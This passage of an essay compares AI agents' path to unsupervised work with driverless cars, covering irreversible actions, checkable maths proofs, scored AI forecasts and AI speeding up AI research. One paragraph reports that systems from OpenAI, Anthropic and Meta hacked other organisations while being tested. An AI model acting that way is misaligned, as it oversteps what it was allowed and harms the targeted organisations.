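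Evidence about agents can also accumulate much faster than evidence about driverless cars. Proving that an agent makes a serious mistake less than once in a million actions takes about 3 million actions without one. Anthropic recorded its agents taking a billion actions a month, a rate that reaches 3 million in about two hours. Waymo took more than five years after opening in Phoenix to approach the minimum mileage for a similar test of deaths. But the test works only if someone can recognise the mistakes, and a subtle error in a data analysis, unlike a crash, may never be noticed.

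California decides when a company may remove its safety drivers, but no permit is needed to stop watching an AI agent. Unsupervised agents may therefore become common too early, and a correct forecast of when people will stop supervising them could be a poor guide to when agents will be reliable enough to work unsupervised.

Changing a live system is the agent work that most resembles driving. For example, an agent might have to delete duplicate customer records from a database that a bank is using. It can rehearse on a copy, much as a developer tests a car in simulation, but the real records keep changing. If it deletes the wrong ones, payments may fail within seconds. Last night's backup would restore the old records but not this morning's transactions. Because the agent gets no second attempt, it must itself provide most of the nines of reliability.

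Irreversible actions are uncommon, but a long job can include several. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, a job of 1,000 actions would include eight, and an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time would get all eight right in only 92% of such jobs.

Computer-checked proofs are at the other extreme. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a benchmark of 68 significant mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Each is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and the AI has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. An agent could fail a thousand times without harming anyone, and one success is enough. People would then mainly need to check that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians intended.

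Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts two kinds of recent news that fit these extremes. OpenAI's system produced new mathematical results with proofs that outsiders could check. But systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations while the companies were testing them. Taylor thinks AI's abilities are growing faster than people's capacity to check them.

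### Forecasts that were too slow

Anyone who learned from driverless cars to expect delays would have forecast recent AI benchmarks badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18. That slippage is similar to that in General Motors' and Baidu's forecasts for driverless cars, and much less than in Musk's.

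The errors were largest in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years later, Alpöge and Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a 2025 bet that AI would not be able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Christiano had made the opposite error by being too optimistic about cars.

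These forecasts concern different things, however, so the table separates test scores, use in general, and use without supervision. It adds forecasts from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*; two articles by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*; and a small scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

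| Kind | Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40%, median | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Test score | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September | Todd |
| Test score | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), 2026 | 14%, median expert | 33% soon after the survey | FRI |
| Test score | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | Reached in April | Todd |
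| Use | Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4%, most forecasters | 5.7% | Todd |
| Use | Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Unsupervised use | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Yes | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Unsupervised use | Driverless share of ride-hailing, 2027 | 7.3%, median expert | Not yet due | FRI |

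Forecasters clearly underestimated AI's test scores, though not every time, and underestimated by smaller margins how much people would use and pay for AI. The table is not enough to tell whether they underestimated unsupervised use. AI Forecast Ledger has settled only five forecasts, which it chose because they were attention-grabbing, and "join the workforce" could mean working with or without supervision. The superforecaster FRI interviewed expects driverless cars to make up only 2.2% of ride-hailing in 2027, less than a third of the experts' median. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

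Scoring forecasts before they are due makes them look more cautious than they are, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in April but can't be proved too high until the year ends. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may yet prove too high. Lists of failed driving predictions leave out forecasts that aren't yet due, which makes forecasts look too optimistic instead. Still, early scoring can't explain the miss on FrontierMath, where the score was nearly three times Todd's forecast three months before the forecast was due.

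Todd attributes his errors partly to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Near the top of the scale, the same reasoning applies to the failure rate. On FrontierMath, the share of problems that AI failed to solve fell from 60% to 6% in nine months, a tenfold reduction.

### Work that no program can check

FrontierMath's answers are easy for a program to verify, which helps explain the speed. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said in 2026 that AI improves fastest on tasks that a program can easily verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

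This weakens Christiano's reply where it matters most for autonomy. Programmers can quickly check whether code passes its tests, but not whether they are building the right product. Similarly, it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's view that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check. If little carries over, forecasters can't use FrontierMath scores to predict when AI agents will work unsupervised, however fast the scores rise.

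Open-ended work isn't much like driving either. The rejected papers were presumably too weak overall, whereas driverless cars handle ordinary trips well and fail in unusual situations. An agent with poor judgment needs checking every day, so its owner would at least know not to leave it unsupervised.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how quickly AI has effects. One of their examples is the resistance to driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Reliability is therefore only one condition for unsupervised use, and a bank could have a reliable enough agent for years before changing its rules to let the agent work alone.

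### When AI helps to build AI

Unlike driverless cars, AI agents can help engineers design better versions of them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. Previously, even the most bullish of them had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029.

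Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it would lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on each improvement speeding up the next. It is still a reason not to apply the cars' halving times to agents. Even without compounding, doubling the pace of progress would halve the wait for each additional nine of reliability.

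Speeding up part of the work may speed up the whole much less, because one weak skill, here judgment, can hold back the rest, as it can with capability checklists. Suppose AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast as people, while people do the remaining 20%, mostly deciding what to try, at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes only 3.6 times as fast, and it could never go more than five times as fast, even if AI did its share instantly.

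Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a limit close to the present pace, but a bottleneck in judgment might appear only once AI had taken over most of the other work. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to read it.
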